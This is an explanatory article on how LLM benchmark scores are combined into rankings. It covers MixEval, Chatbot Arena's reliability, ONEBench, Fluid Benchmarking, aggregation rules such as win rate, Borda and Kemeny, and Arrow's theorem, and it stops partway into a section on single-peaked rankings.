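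Noise also persists when models score close to the maximum. Lin and Lin examined 32 pairs of models in which both models averaged at least 95% across three maths competitions and their totals differed by one correct answer in 180. In a second set of attempts at the same questions, 8 of the 32 pairs changed order.

### Averaging several measures of the same answers

A different kind of average combines several ways of scoring the same answers. *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, tested 15 models on summarising 850 European Union legal documents, using three prompts ranging from generic to very specific. It scored each summary on its factual correctness and, in two ways, on its similarity to a reference summary. It then measured how well the rankings agreed across prompts.

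| Measure | Average Kendall correlation between prompts |
|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 (similarity to the reference) | 0.505 |
| SemScore (similarity to the reference) | 0.644 |
| Factual Correctness | 0.695 |
| Mean of the three measures | 0.683 |

The three separate measures had an average correlation of 0.615, so the combined score was steadier than a typical one of them. Of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, about 17 were reversed on the combined score, compared with 20 on a typical measure. Individual models still moved by as many as seven places on the combined score.

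Factual correctness alone was slightly steadier than the mean of the three measures. It also had by far the widest range of scores, with a gap of 0.47 between the best and worst models, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for the other two. When unscaled scores are averaged, the measure with the widest range has the most influence on the order, so much of the mean's stability may come from factual correctness. The experiment covers one task and one dataset, and it supports only a limited version of the argument for averaging, because the three measures share the same documents and answers, and any bias in the choice of documents affects all of them.

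### When a smaller set does better

The formula assumes that every benchmark is equally noisy. When their noise levels differ, adding a benchmark can make the average worse. Suppose four benchmarks have independent errors of 2 points each, so their mean has an error of 1 point. Adding a fifth with an independent error of 6 points raises the variance of the mean to (4 × 2² + 6²)/5² = 2.08, and the error to 1.4 points. With four equally noisy benchmarks, a fifth makes the average worse if its error is more than 1.5 times theirs. It would still help if given a small enough weight, but a plain average weights all benchmarks equally.

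By contrast, a benchmark on which all models get the same score does not change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every total. When the models' true scores are close together, a benchmark distorts the ranking only if their measured scores vary by chance.

*MÖVE* reports a similar result. On summarisation, the best model was statistically ahead of all 38 others. Averaging summarisation with question answering and topic extraction, which were measured less precisely, left the top ten models statistically indistinguishable. Real differences between the tasks probably contributed, because a model that leads in summarisation may be ordinary at answering questions.

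Small datasets caused some of the imprecision. One summarisation set had 40 examples while public sets had more than 800, and all counted equally. Weighting each set by its size narrowed the confidence intervals by 56% to 68% and reduced the leading group in question answering from 16 models to 4. The developers kept equal weights because the small sets contained the material closest to German public administration and would have had little influence if weighted by size.

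Heineman and colleagues tested averages on a common decision for AI developers, choosing the training data for a large model. A developer can train a small model on each candidate dataset and choose the dataset whose model scores best. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which the small models' order matches the order of large models trained on the same data. The study used 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. If the orders matched for 240 pairs, decision accuracy would be 80%, equivalent to a Kendall correlation of 0.6.

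The researchers used models with 60 million parameters to predict the order of models with about a billion. They scored the tasks by how much probability a model gave to the correct answer. Some of the results were:

| Task or average | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of 4 coding tasks | 96.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.6% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 94.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 91.5% |
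| Average of 6 maths tasks | 88.3% |
| Average of 19 knowledge tasks | 71.3% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 68.9% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60.8% |

The 30-task average picked the better training data less often than 17 of the 20 single tasks the paper lists beside it. But the average of the four coding tasks did better than either of the two coding tasks the paper lists separately.

These percentages also don't share a common standard, because Heineman and colleagues compared small and large models on the same task or the same average. HumanEval's 95.6% measures how well small models' programming scores predicted large models' programming scores, not how often HumanEval identified the best data for general use. A narrow test can be very consistent without measuring most of what a developer wants to know.

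The average did better in other settings. With small models of 150 million parameters and ordinary scores such as accuracy, the 30-task average reached 77.0% and beat 10 of the 15 single tasks listed. Smaller models' average scores also predicted the average score of a 13-billion-parameter model with an error of 1.03%, lower than the error for 15 of 20 single tasks. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when predicting an average score, even if the order of closely matched models remains uncertain.

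Heineman and colleagues don't explain why the 30-task average ordered the datasets so poorly, but a few noisy tasks could be responsible. The probability-based scores have no fixed upper limit, so an unreliable task with a wide range of scores can outweigh many good ones in a plain average. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints of both small and large models raised the accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, which suggests that random variation during training causes part of the problem.

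Some of the averages may have been unstable for a more mundane reason. For the largest model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, the knowledge average varied by 5.6% between checkpoints, although none of the tasks the paper lists for that average varied by more than 2.1%. An average can't vary more than its most variable task, so either an unlisted task was extremely unstable or some checkpoints lacked results, and neither would be evidence against averaging itself.

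The clearest evidence for removing noisy members from an average comes from MMLU. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each of its 57 subjects. Signal is the largest gap between any two models divided by the models' mean score, and noise is the variation between checkpoints described earlier. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but their ratio explained about 63% of the variation in it. The researchers then built a reduced MMLU by adding subjects one at a time, from the highest ratio down. The top 16 subjects had a decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than all 57. On AutoBencher, six subtasks beat the full set by 5 points.

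Low ratios may partly reflect bad questions. An earlier audit found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be there by chance alone, so the connection is fairly weak. Part of the gain from selection may be luck, because Heineman and colleagues chose and tested the subjects with models trained on the same 25 datasets. A test of 16 subjects also leaves out the other 41.

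Averaging can make a score steadier but less accurate. Lin and Lin estimated 21 models' accuracy on HMMT, a maths competition, from a single attempt at each question plus scores on four other tests. Two of these were also maths competitions, and the other two tested following instructions and reading long documents. An equal average of all five varied least from one HMMT attempt to the next, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, but its typical error was 8.8 points. Giving 94% of the weight to the three maths tests raised the standard deviation to 3.5 points but cut the typical error to 5.7. For measuring maths ability, the bias added by the unrelated tests was larger than the noise they removed. The size of the improvement from reweighting is very uncertain because the models came from only six groups.

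## Building one test from questions of many benchmarks

Someone building a test from individual questions can take a thousand from one benchmark and twenty from another, and can leave out skewed topics and faulty questions that an average of the benchmarks' scores would include. MixEval, which is modelled on what people ask on the web, is a detailed example.

### How MixEval chose its questions

Ni and colleagues wanted to reproduce Chatbot Arena's rankings without the expense of collecting votes. They estimated that evaluating one model there would cost about $2,936 at 5 cents per vote. Their procedure has four steps:

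1. Collect real queries. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for questions and requests from users. A language model, Vicuna 33B, first flagged about 20,000 passages. GPT-4 checked them, and the researchers used its labels to train Vicuna further. The improved version found 2 million queries, from which GPT-4 Turbo removed false hits and anything that involved images or other media.
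2. Replace each query with a benchmark question. Web queries have no answer key, so a program compares each sampled query with the questions in 18 existing benchmarks and takes the most similar one. It measures similarity by converting both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A forum post asking who first climbed Everest might, for example, bring in a trivia question about a mountaineer. The models under test see only the benchmark question. MixEval has 4,000 of these.
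3. Draw a hard subset, MixEval-Hard, with 1,000 questions. Each question's difficulty score is the sum of the accuracies of all the models that got it wrong. If only two models miss a question, and their accuracies are 0.9 and 0.6, it scores 1.5. A random draw favours high scores but rejects questions that would take the mix of topics too far from MixEval's.
4. Refresh the test. The researchers draw a new sample of web queries and repeat the matching, which takes less than a minute. They can also use a newer crawl or add benchmarks to the pool.

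Selecting hard questions can distort comparisons between older and newer models. *What does your benchmark actually measure?* by shash42 gives an extreme case in which a designer keeps only the 30% of questions that one model gets wrong. That model scores zero, while an equally able model with unrelated errors would score 70%. Real models' errors overlap, so the gap would be smaller. MixEval-Hard reduces the effect by using many models' answers to determine difficulty, but Ni and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo may score lower if only its answers are used.

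Choosing difficult questions also tends to pick out ones with wrong answer keys, because good models' correct answers to them are marked wrong. One question in MixEval asks how many men the actress Elizabeth Taylor divorced, and the official answer is seven. She had seven husbands, but one died while they were married, so models that answered six lost the point. Ni and colleagues considered such errors too rare to affect the ranking. But OpenAI found many faulty tasks among those that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, so the risk is real.

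### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The published results cover models from early 2024. Ni and colleagues compared their rankings with the arena's ratings of May 2024 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard, higher than for any other benchmark they examined. MixEval-Hard matched the arena's overall ranking slightly better than the arena's English-only ranking did. Running MixEval took 6% of the time and money needed to run MMLU. Schmid's *Evaluating Open LLMs with MixEval* puts the cost of a run at about $0.60.

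High correlations are easier to reach when the models differ greatly in ability. The arena ratings in the MixEval results range from 927 to 1287. With a gap that large, the stronger model should win about 89% of votes, and almost any sensible test would rank the two correctly. Among the ten models with the highest arena ratings, the correlation falls to 0.66 for MixEval, but only to 0.92 for the harder questions of MixEval-Hard. Qwen-Max ranked ninth of the ten in the arena and fourth on MixEval, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked second in the arena and sixth on MixEval. Ten models is a small sample, and some of them have nearly equal ratings, but these results suggest that MixEval's overall correlation of 0.93 depends heavily on the weaker models.

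The leading models are now much closer together. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the arena, the top ten in early September 2026 were all within about 15 points of one another. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes. The leader and the runner-up were 2 points apart, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points, so the arena can't establish their order. A new mixture would have to reproduce much finer distinctions than MixEval did.

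### Choosing questions and choosing proportions

The most important result for question-level mixing comes from comparing MixEval with two simpler mixtures. One contained equal numbers of questions from every benchmark. The other used MixEval's proportions but drew the questions at random within each benchmark. Ni and colleagues found that both correlated clearly less well with the arena than MixEval did, and that the second was hardly better than the first.

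In this test, the proportion of questions from each benchmark made little difference, and the gain came from selecting particular questions within each benchmark. A weighted average of whole-benchmark scores can't reproduce that gain, because weights change only the proportions.

The same selection also improved single benchmarks. Ni and colleagues separately examined the selected questions from each of the ten benchmarks with the most questions in MixEval. All ten subsets agreed better with the arena than the full benchmarks did. The increase was more than 40% for four of them, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physics). A subset covers fewer topics than the full benchmark, so greater breadth can't explain the improvement. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty may contribute.

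Other results suggest that breadth and realistic topics are not enough. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches and resemble web queries fairly well, yet the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the arena. GSM8K, a narrow set of school maths problems, reached 0.78.

Combining benchmarks still helped, since the complete mixture did better than any of the ten subsets. The evidence therefore suggests that selecting questions and pooling them each help separately, but the relative size of the two effects is uncertain. In their wider comparison of benchmarks, Ni and colleagues ran MixEval themselves with one grading method but took the scores of ordinary benchmarks from public leaderboards. If they did the same here, some of the improvement in the single benchmarks may come from more consistent testing or from a different set of models.

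MixEval is also less varied than its pool of 18 benchmarks suggests, because three of them account for 65% of the questions. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, supplied 31.2%, MMLU 21.4% and DROP 12.4%.

A rough calculation can assume that every benchmark has an independent bias of the same typical size. The variance that remains after mixing is then proportional to the sum of the squared shares. This sum is 1/18, or 0.056, for 18 equal shares. For MixEval's shares it is about 0.17, roughly what six equal benchmarks would give. The calculation ignores the matching, which may have removed some of the biases within each benchmark. Even so, a model that is unusually good at trivia has a clear advantage on MixEval.

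That emphasis may be appropriate if people mostly search the web for answers to factual questions. But the matching can choose only from questions that already exist. If many people ask for help with a difficult email and the pool has nothing similar, the program still selects the nearest question, which may be about something else. Ni and colleagues also concede that their crawl, their query detector and the web's users all introduce some bias.

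### Human votes as a yardstick

A correlation with Chatbot Arena is evidence of quality only if the arena ranks models well. Its visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a positive strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a/(a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models through shared opponents even if no vote compared them directly.

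Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of several noisy ratings biases the result upward, because the highest rating is likely to belong to a version that was lucky.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is unsurprising, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company allowed to keep only the higher rating would have gained four places by chance. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

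Companies can also train their models for the arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. The researchers then trained three copies of a model with different amounts of arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, with a language model as the judge. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a fixed rival, and the copy whose training examples were 70% arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower than the first on MMLU, 65.9% compared with 66.5%, so the improvement was specific to arena-style prompts.

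Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete in the arena. The organisers disputed several of the findings and argued that the bias from private testing disappears quickly as new votes arrive. They also promised to label some ratings as provisional until a model has received 2,000 further votes after release. New votes correct a lucky rating but not an advantage gained by training on arena data. The organisers now have a commercial interest too. Their paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

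These findings don't invalidate MixEval's correlations. The direct evidence of private testing comes from early 2025, months after Ni and colleagues made their comparison, and advantages of a few dozen points would barely affect a ranking that spans 360 points. Such advantages matter more when models are closely matched.

Another problem is that arena prompts are more technical than ordinary web queries, as Ni and colleagues observed. MixEval therefore imitates the questions of one population but is judged by its agreement with the votes of another. A mixture that represented web users perfectly might agree less well with the arena. If agreement with voters is the only goal, a designer can learn the weight of each question directly from human preferences, which MixEval doesn't do.

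### New versions from the same pool

Ni and colleagues built five versions of MixEval from different samples of web queries and ran five models on all of them. The standard deviation of a model's score across the versions averaged 0.36 points. They report that 85% of the distinct questions in two versions combined appeared in only one of them. At that rate, two versions of 4,000 questions each share about 1,040 questions, roughly a quarter of each version.

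The standard deviation of 0.36 is small, as expected for a long test. For a model that scores 77.6%, the average in this experiment, the standard error on 4,000 questions is about 0.66 points, so even separate random samples would usually give scores within a point or so of each other. The experiment also measured the stability of scores, not ranks. Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral-Small averaged 80.3 and 80.6, close enough that their order could change from one version to the next.

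More importantly, every version draws on the same 18 benchmarks. If those benchmarks underrepresent medical questions, so does each new version, and the scores can agree perfectly while sharing the error. New versions also protect only against training on one particular selection of questions. The benchmarks are all public, and a developer who has trained on all of them has trained on every version that anyone can draw from them. *MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024), a successor to MixEval, acknowledges that refreshing the questions reduces contamination without fully solving it.

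MixEval-X extends the approach to images, video, audio and agent tasks. When benchmarks with answer keys exist, as for questions about images, the researchers again match them to web queries. For tasks such as generating a picture, a language model turns real queries into test tasks, and paid workers compare the results. MixEval-X's rankings correlated at up to 0.98 with rankings from human votes.

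The original MixEval appears to be inactive. Its developers promised on the project page to update it monthly, but a copy of the data on Hugging Face contains only two versions, from June and August 2024. In January 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. It scored 89.9% on the standard version, which left little room for stronger models to score higher.

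### Pooling every question

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, proposed keeping all the questions and letting users choose among them. ONEBench is a pool of individual questions and records of how models did on each. Its language version includes questions from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard as well as votes from Chatbot Arena. A biochemist can search for "antibodies", and the system ranks the models only on related questions.

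The records use different kinds of scores, and many models have answered only some of the questions. ONEBench handles this by converting the scores on each question into a ranking of models. If models A and B answer a question correctly and C doesn't, A and B rank above C. A question with graded scores may produce a full ranking of the models.

The system combines these orders with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Each model again has a positive strength. The probability of a particular order is the result of a series of choices: the first place goes to a model with a probability equal to its share of the total strength, and the next place goes to one of the remaining models by the same rule. For three models with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is

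3/(3 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 1/3

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make all the observed orders most probable. This works even if no two models have answered exactly the same questions, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with rankings by mean score on four leaderboards. Kendall's correlation was 0.99 for the Open LLM Leaderboard and 0.88 for HELM, but only 0.80 and 0.64 for two suites of tests with images. In the last case, about 18% of model pairs were in the opposite order. These correlations measure only how closely the two methods agree, so they can't show which is better. Ghosh and colleagues themselves call the mean-score ranking "suboptimal" but used it because real data offers no other standard. Some of the disagreement may arise because ONEBench counts each question equally, which gives large benchmarks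 more influence.

To test how well the method works with missing data, Ghosh and colleagues deleted up to 99% of the data at random, removing whole questions in one experiment and individual models' results in the other. In both, the correlation with the mean-score ranking stayed nearly the same until about 95% of the data was missing, which suggests that a pool could need only a twentieth of the evaluations.

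This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a twentieth of a very large pool is still a long test. Perlitz and colleagues had already found that a tenth of HELM's questions gave nearly the same ranking. Random deletion is also an easier test than real score tables, where the gaps depend on which results developers choose to report. A developer who leaves out its model's worst results makes the model look stronger. ONEBench can fill in for missing comparisons, but it has no way to identify why they are missing.

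ONEBench also provides a way to separate noise from differences between topics. Ghosh and colleagues ranked models on questions about each of 40 topics and on equally many questions chosen at random, then compared both kinds of ranking with the ranking from the full pool. The table gives the average Kendall correlations.

| Number of questions | Random questions | Questions on one topic |
|---|---|---|
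| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 random questions, about 3.5% of model pairs were in a different order from the full ranking, compared with 8.5% for 1,000 questions on one topic. The first figure reflects noise, and most of the difference between the two presumably reflects real strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects. The topic rankings probably approach the full ranking at 10,000 questions partly because a search for that many has to include loosely related ones. A single ranking from the full pool would hide differences between subjects that are useful to the biochemist.

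### Fitting the questions to the model

MixEval and a ONEBench search give every model the same selection of questions. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because a question that almost every strong model answers correctly is little help in ranking those models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, chooses different questions for each model, like an adaptive school test that becomes harder after a correct answer.

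The method first uses item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing, to estimate two properties of each question from the answers of 102 earlier models. One is its difficulty. The other is its discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. The test then proceeds one question at a time. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the unused question with the most information:

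information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the estimated chance that this model will answer correctly. At p = 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.0475. If two questions discriminate equally well, one that the model has a 50% chance of getting right is therefore about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of getting right.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints from the training of six models, using the six original benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They measured how much a model's score moved up and down between checkpoints, relative to its overall change during training. A value of 10 means that the total movement was about ten times the overall change. They also tested whether a model's estimated rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and recorded by how many places the prediction missed. The results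 for 50 questions were:

| Questions | Score | Movement between checkpoints | Error in predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Percentage correct | 19.1 | 15.2 |
| Random | Estimated ability | 15.7 | 11.1 |
| Chosen for each model | Estimated ability | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Fluid Benchmarking reduced the movement by about two thirds. Most of that reduction came from choosing the questions, while changing the scoring method did more to improve the predicted ranks. Fifty well-chosen questions gave a steadier curve than 500 random questions scored with ordinary percentages, for which the movement was still 10.2.

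Selecting questions by information also avoids the problem that selecting by difficulty causes in MixEval-Hard. If a question has a wrong answer key, strong models fail it about as often as weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the program rarely selects it. In tests with 100 questions from MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in random selections and 0.01 in theirs.

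These results concern a single model during training, so they don't directly show that the method ranks rival models more reliably. Because each model receives different questions, comparisons between models are also less precise than they would be if every model answered the same ones. The estimates also need regular updates, because the method treats all questions that no earlier model could answer as equally difficult and can't distinguish between new models that can answer some of them.

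Fluid Benchmarking also kept its six benchmarks separate. Hofmann and colleagues tried placing all the questions on a single ability scale, but this gave worse results than a separate scale for each benchmark.

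## Rules for turning many scores into one ranking

Keeping benchmarks separate, as Hofmann and colleagues did, leaves each model with several scores. Anyone who wants a single ranking then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns those scores into one order. Reasonable rules can rank the same models differently, and adding more questions to the benchmarks won't remove these differences.

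### The main rules

Suppose a full score table has m models and n benchmarks, and s(i, j) is the score of model i on benchmark j. (Tables with empty cells need further methods.) The mean score is the simplest rule:

mean score of i = (1/n) × Σⱼ s(i, j)

The mean of standardised scores first converts each score into a distance from the benchmark's average, measured in standard deviations:

z(i, j) = (s(i, j) − μ(j))/σ(j)

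Here μ(j) and σ(j) are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on benchmark j. Each model's result is the mean of its z values.

Mean win rate ignores the size of the gaps and uses only the order of the models on each benchmark:

mean win rate of i = Σⱼ (number of models that i beats on j)/(n(m − 1))

If there are no ties, a model ranked r out of m models beats m − r rivals. The mean win rate therefore equals (m − mean rank)/(m − 1) and gives the same order as the mean rank. Both are equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method from 1781 that adds up each candidate's places.

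Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. Model A beats model B if more benchmarks rank A above B than B above A. The results don't always form a consistent ranking.

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the benchmarks, where a disagreement is a pair of models that the ranking and a benchmark put in opposite orders. It therefore also has the highest average Kendall correlation with the benchmarks' rankings. Finding it can take a lot of computing, because 20 models have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and no known method solves every large case quickly. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) treats the Kemeny consensus as the ideal but uses the Borda count as an approximation in its experiments. The Borda ranking never has more than five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny consensus.

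### One table under several rules

In this invented table, three models have taken benchmarks X, Y and Z:

| Model | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 72 | 30 |
| B | 89 | 71 | 45 |
| C | 90 | 66 | 40 |

The rules give these results (a lower mean rank is better):

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 64.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 | B, C, A |
| Mean standardised score | 0.26 | 0.12 | -0.38 | A, B, C |
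| Mean rank | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | A, B, C |
| Mean win rate | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | A, B, C |

Pairwise majority also gives the order A, B, C, because A beats both rivals on X and Y, and B beats C on Y and Z. The Kemeny consensus is the same order, which disagrees with the benchmarks on three of the nine pairwise comparisons. The mean score's order, B, C, A, disagrees on five.

Model A comes first under most of the rules but last by mean score. Scores span 2 points on X, 6 on Y and 15 on Z. A leads B by 2 points on X and 1 on Y but trails it by 15 on Z. Ranking by mean score gives the same order as ranking by Z alone. As with MÖVE's summarisation measures, the scores with the widest spread have the most influence.

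Spread depends partly on units. If Z's publisher reported scores out of 10 instead of 100, A, B and C would score 3, 4.5 and 4 on it, and the mean score would rank them A, B, C. Rescaling each test so that random guessing counts as zero, as Hugging Face did, doesn't equalise the spreads. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it multiplies every gap by 4/3, whether wide or narrow.

These rankings don't establish that A is the better model. Standardising treats A's 2-point lead over B on X as slightly larger than B's 15-point lead on Z, because the scores on X are close together. That is reasonable if points on X are hard to gain. A makes 18% fewer errors than B on X, and B makes 21% fewer errors than A on Z, so the two leads are similar when measured by the relative reduction in errors. But if X has only a few hundred questions, a 2-point gap could easily be noise, and standardising magnifies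 it.

Rules based on ranks have the same weakness. If A and B swapped their scores on Y, each score would change by only one point, but B would move ahead of A by mean rank and by standardised score. The order by mean score would stay the same.

Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Encoder vs Decoder*, tried to combine the strengths of both approaches for ScandEval, their suite for Germanic languages. They wanted a rule with five properties:

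1. Every task has equal weight.
2. Results are comparable across languages.
3. Differences that aren't statistically significant don't count.
4. Larger gaps count for more.
5. A new model barely changes the other models' scores.

They judge that the mean score has the last three properties and the mean rank has the first two. Their own rule gives the best model on each dataset a 1, then works down the list, adding the gap in standard deviations whenever the next model is significantly worse. A model's final score is its average over the datasets. If gaps of up to 2 points in the invented table aren't significant and larger ones are, this rule ranks the models B, A, C, a third order from the same nine scores.

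### What the suites use, and why HELM changed

The mean score has been the usual choice since GLUE, and mean win rate became the main alternative after HELM adopted it. Zhang and Hardt list BigCode (a suite of programming tests) and HEIM (HELM's counterpart for image generators) as other suites that used win rates.

*HELM Lite*, a shorter successor to HELM, kept the win rate because its tasks were scored with different measures. It scored some tasks by exact matches and translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered an average of such different measures "dubious semantically", whereas a win means the same thing on every scale. They acknowledged that a win rate can't be interpreted on its own because it depends on which other models are compared.

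HELM has since moved from win rates to mean scores on its newer leaderboards. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that runs HELM, made the change in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, a suite of five benchmarks. It did so because win rates depend on which models are compared, and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks. It also converted the one score on a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. HELM Long Context, released later in 2025, also reports mean scores. Further changes are unlikely, since HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026 (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*).

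The change brought back the problem of unequal spreads. On HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Stanford CRFM attributed the result mainly to Gemini's high score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems. Other models led on the remaining four benchmarks.

The choice of rule changes the ranking in HELM Long Context, which tests 11 models on five tasks involving very long texts. Scores range from 0.35 to 0.70 on one question-answering task but only from 0.110 to 0.176 on summarisation, so summarisation has little effect on the mean. Re-ranking the published scores by mean rank, with tied models sharing a place, moves Llama 4 Maverick from fifth to second and GPT-4.1 mini from second to fifth. GPT-4.1 stays first under both rules. The models ranked second to fifth by mean score are all between 0.519 and 0.530,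 and each task has only 100 questions, so noise could also account for their order.

MTEB, another well-known suite, tests embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Zhang and Hardt listed it in 2024 among the suites that average scores, but it now uses the Borda count, according to *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026).

Pairwise majority and the Kemeny consensus appear mainly in research proposals. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) adapted eight procedures from social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. A suite's designers would still have to choose among the eight. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) quotes an earlier paper that calls this choice "crucial and at the same time highly subjective". It argues against forcing every comparison into one complete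 order and proposes partial rankings, which can leave some pairs of models unranked. The strictest partial ranking puts one model above another only if every benchmark does. No pair in the invented table meets that condition, so this ranking would leave all three models unranked.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can have a short list of desirable properties all at once. Zhang and Hardt restated the theorem for suites, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Their version has four conditions:

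1. No dictator. No single task determines the final order whatever the other tasks show.
2. Respect for unanimity. If every task ranks one model above another, the final ranking does too.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The final order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two. Adding or removing a third model can't reverse them.
4. Universality. The suite has at least three tasks and three models, the tasks can rank the models in any combination of ways, and the rule must produce a ranking every time.

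No rule that uses only ranks can meet all four conditions. The theorem implies only that each rule fails on some tables, so a rule can still do well on most.

Mean win rate satisfies the first two conditions but fails independence. Pairwise majority satisfies independence, because each comparison involves only two models, but it sometimes produces no ranking. The Kemeny consensus always produces a ranking, so it must violate independence on some tables.

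The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score because the mean uses the sizes of the scores. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' means, so it can't change their order. But using the mean assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark. Zhang and Hardt warn that one task with a wide spread of scores could dominate the mean, which comes close to breaking the first condition. They also point out that gains may be easier on some tasks than on others, even if the scales look alike, so the mean rewards progress on the easier tasks more.

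Standardising reduces the problem of spread but loses independence, because each benchmark's mean and standard deviation depend on which models were tested. Suppose a model D is added to the invented table with scores of 50, 60 and 25, the lowest on all three benchmarks. On X, the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 17.3, and A's lead over B shrinks from 2.4 standard deviations to 0.1. B now ranks first, with a mean standardised score of 0.86 to A's 0.33. Mean win rate would keep the old order, because each of the other models would gain the same three wins over D.

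### Adding a fourth model

A new model can change the order by win rate if it finishes between existing models on some tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. The table shows the order of the models, from best to worst, before and after model 4 joins:

| Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

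Before the addition, model 1 has 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 wins, model 2 has 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10, and model 3 has 7. Zhang and Hardt divide by the number of tasks times the number of models, which gives win rates of 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, so models 1 and 2 tie for first place. Using the number of rivals instead of the number of models would give the same order.

Model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tasks, which brings its total to 19 wins. Model 1 beats model 4 on only six tasks, which brings its total to 16. The new win rates are 16/36 for model 1, 19/36 for model 2 and 9/36 for model 3, so model 2 is now the sole leader. The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but its own rankings give 16/36, and model 2 leads with either figure.

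On each task, the first three models stayed in the same order as before. Model 2 took the lead because the new model loses to it on every task but beats model 1 on some. In principle, a developer could exploit this by releasing a slightly weaker version of its own model. Zhang and Hardt also measured such effects in real suites and found that rankings were easier to upset where results differed more between tasks.

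The same nine tasks also show how pairwise majority can fail. Among the first three models, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 on seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 on five to four. These results form a cycle, so whichever model is ranked first, another beats it. The Kemeny consensus overrides the narrowest result, model 3's win over model 1, and ranks the models 1, 2, 3.

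### Single-peaked rankings

Gordienko and colleagues object to the condition of universality. Arrow's theorem allows any combination of rankings, but rankings from real evaluations are more orderly. If they have enough structure, pairwise majority can satisfy all the other conditions.

The best-known structure of this kind is single-peakedness. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that every ranking has one peak, and models on either side rank lower the farther they are from it. Ordering the models by size might produce such a line. A ranking by speed would peak at the smallest model, and a ranking by accuracy would peak at a larger one.

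Gordienko and colleagues studied HELM's results on MMLU, where each of the 57 subjects has its own scores for accuracy, running time and length of output. In their study the voters are these metrics, and each subject is a separate election. Two subjects show the difference that structure makes:

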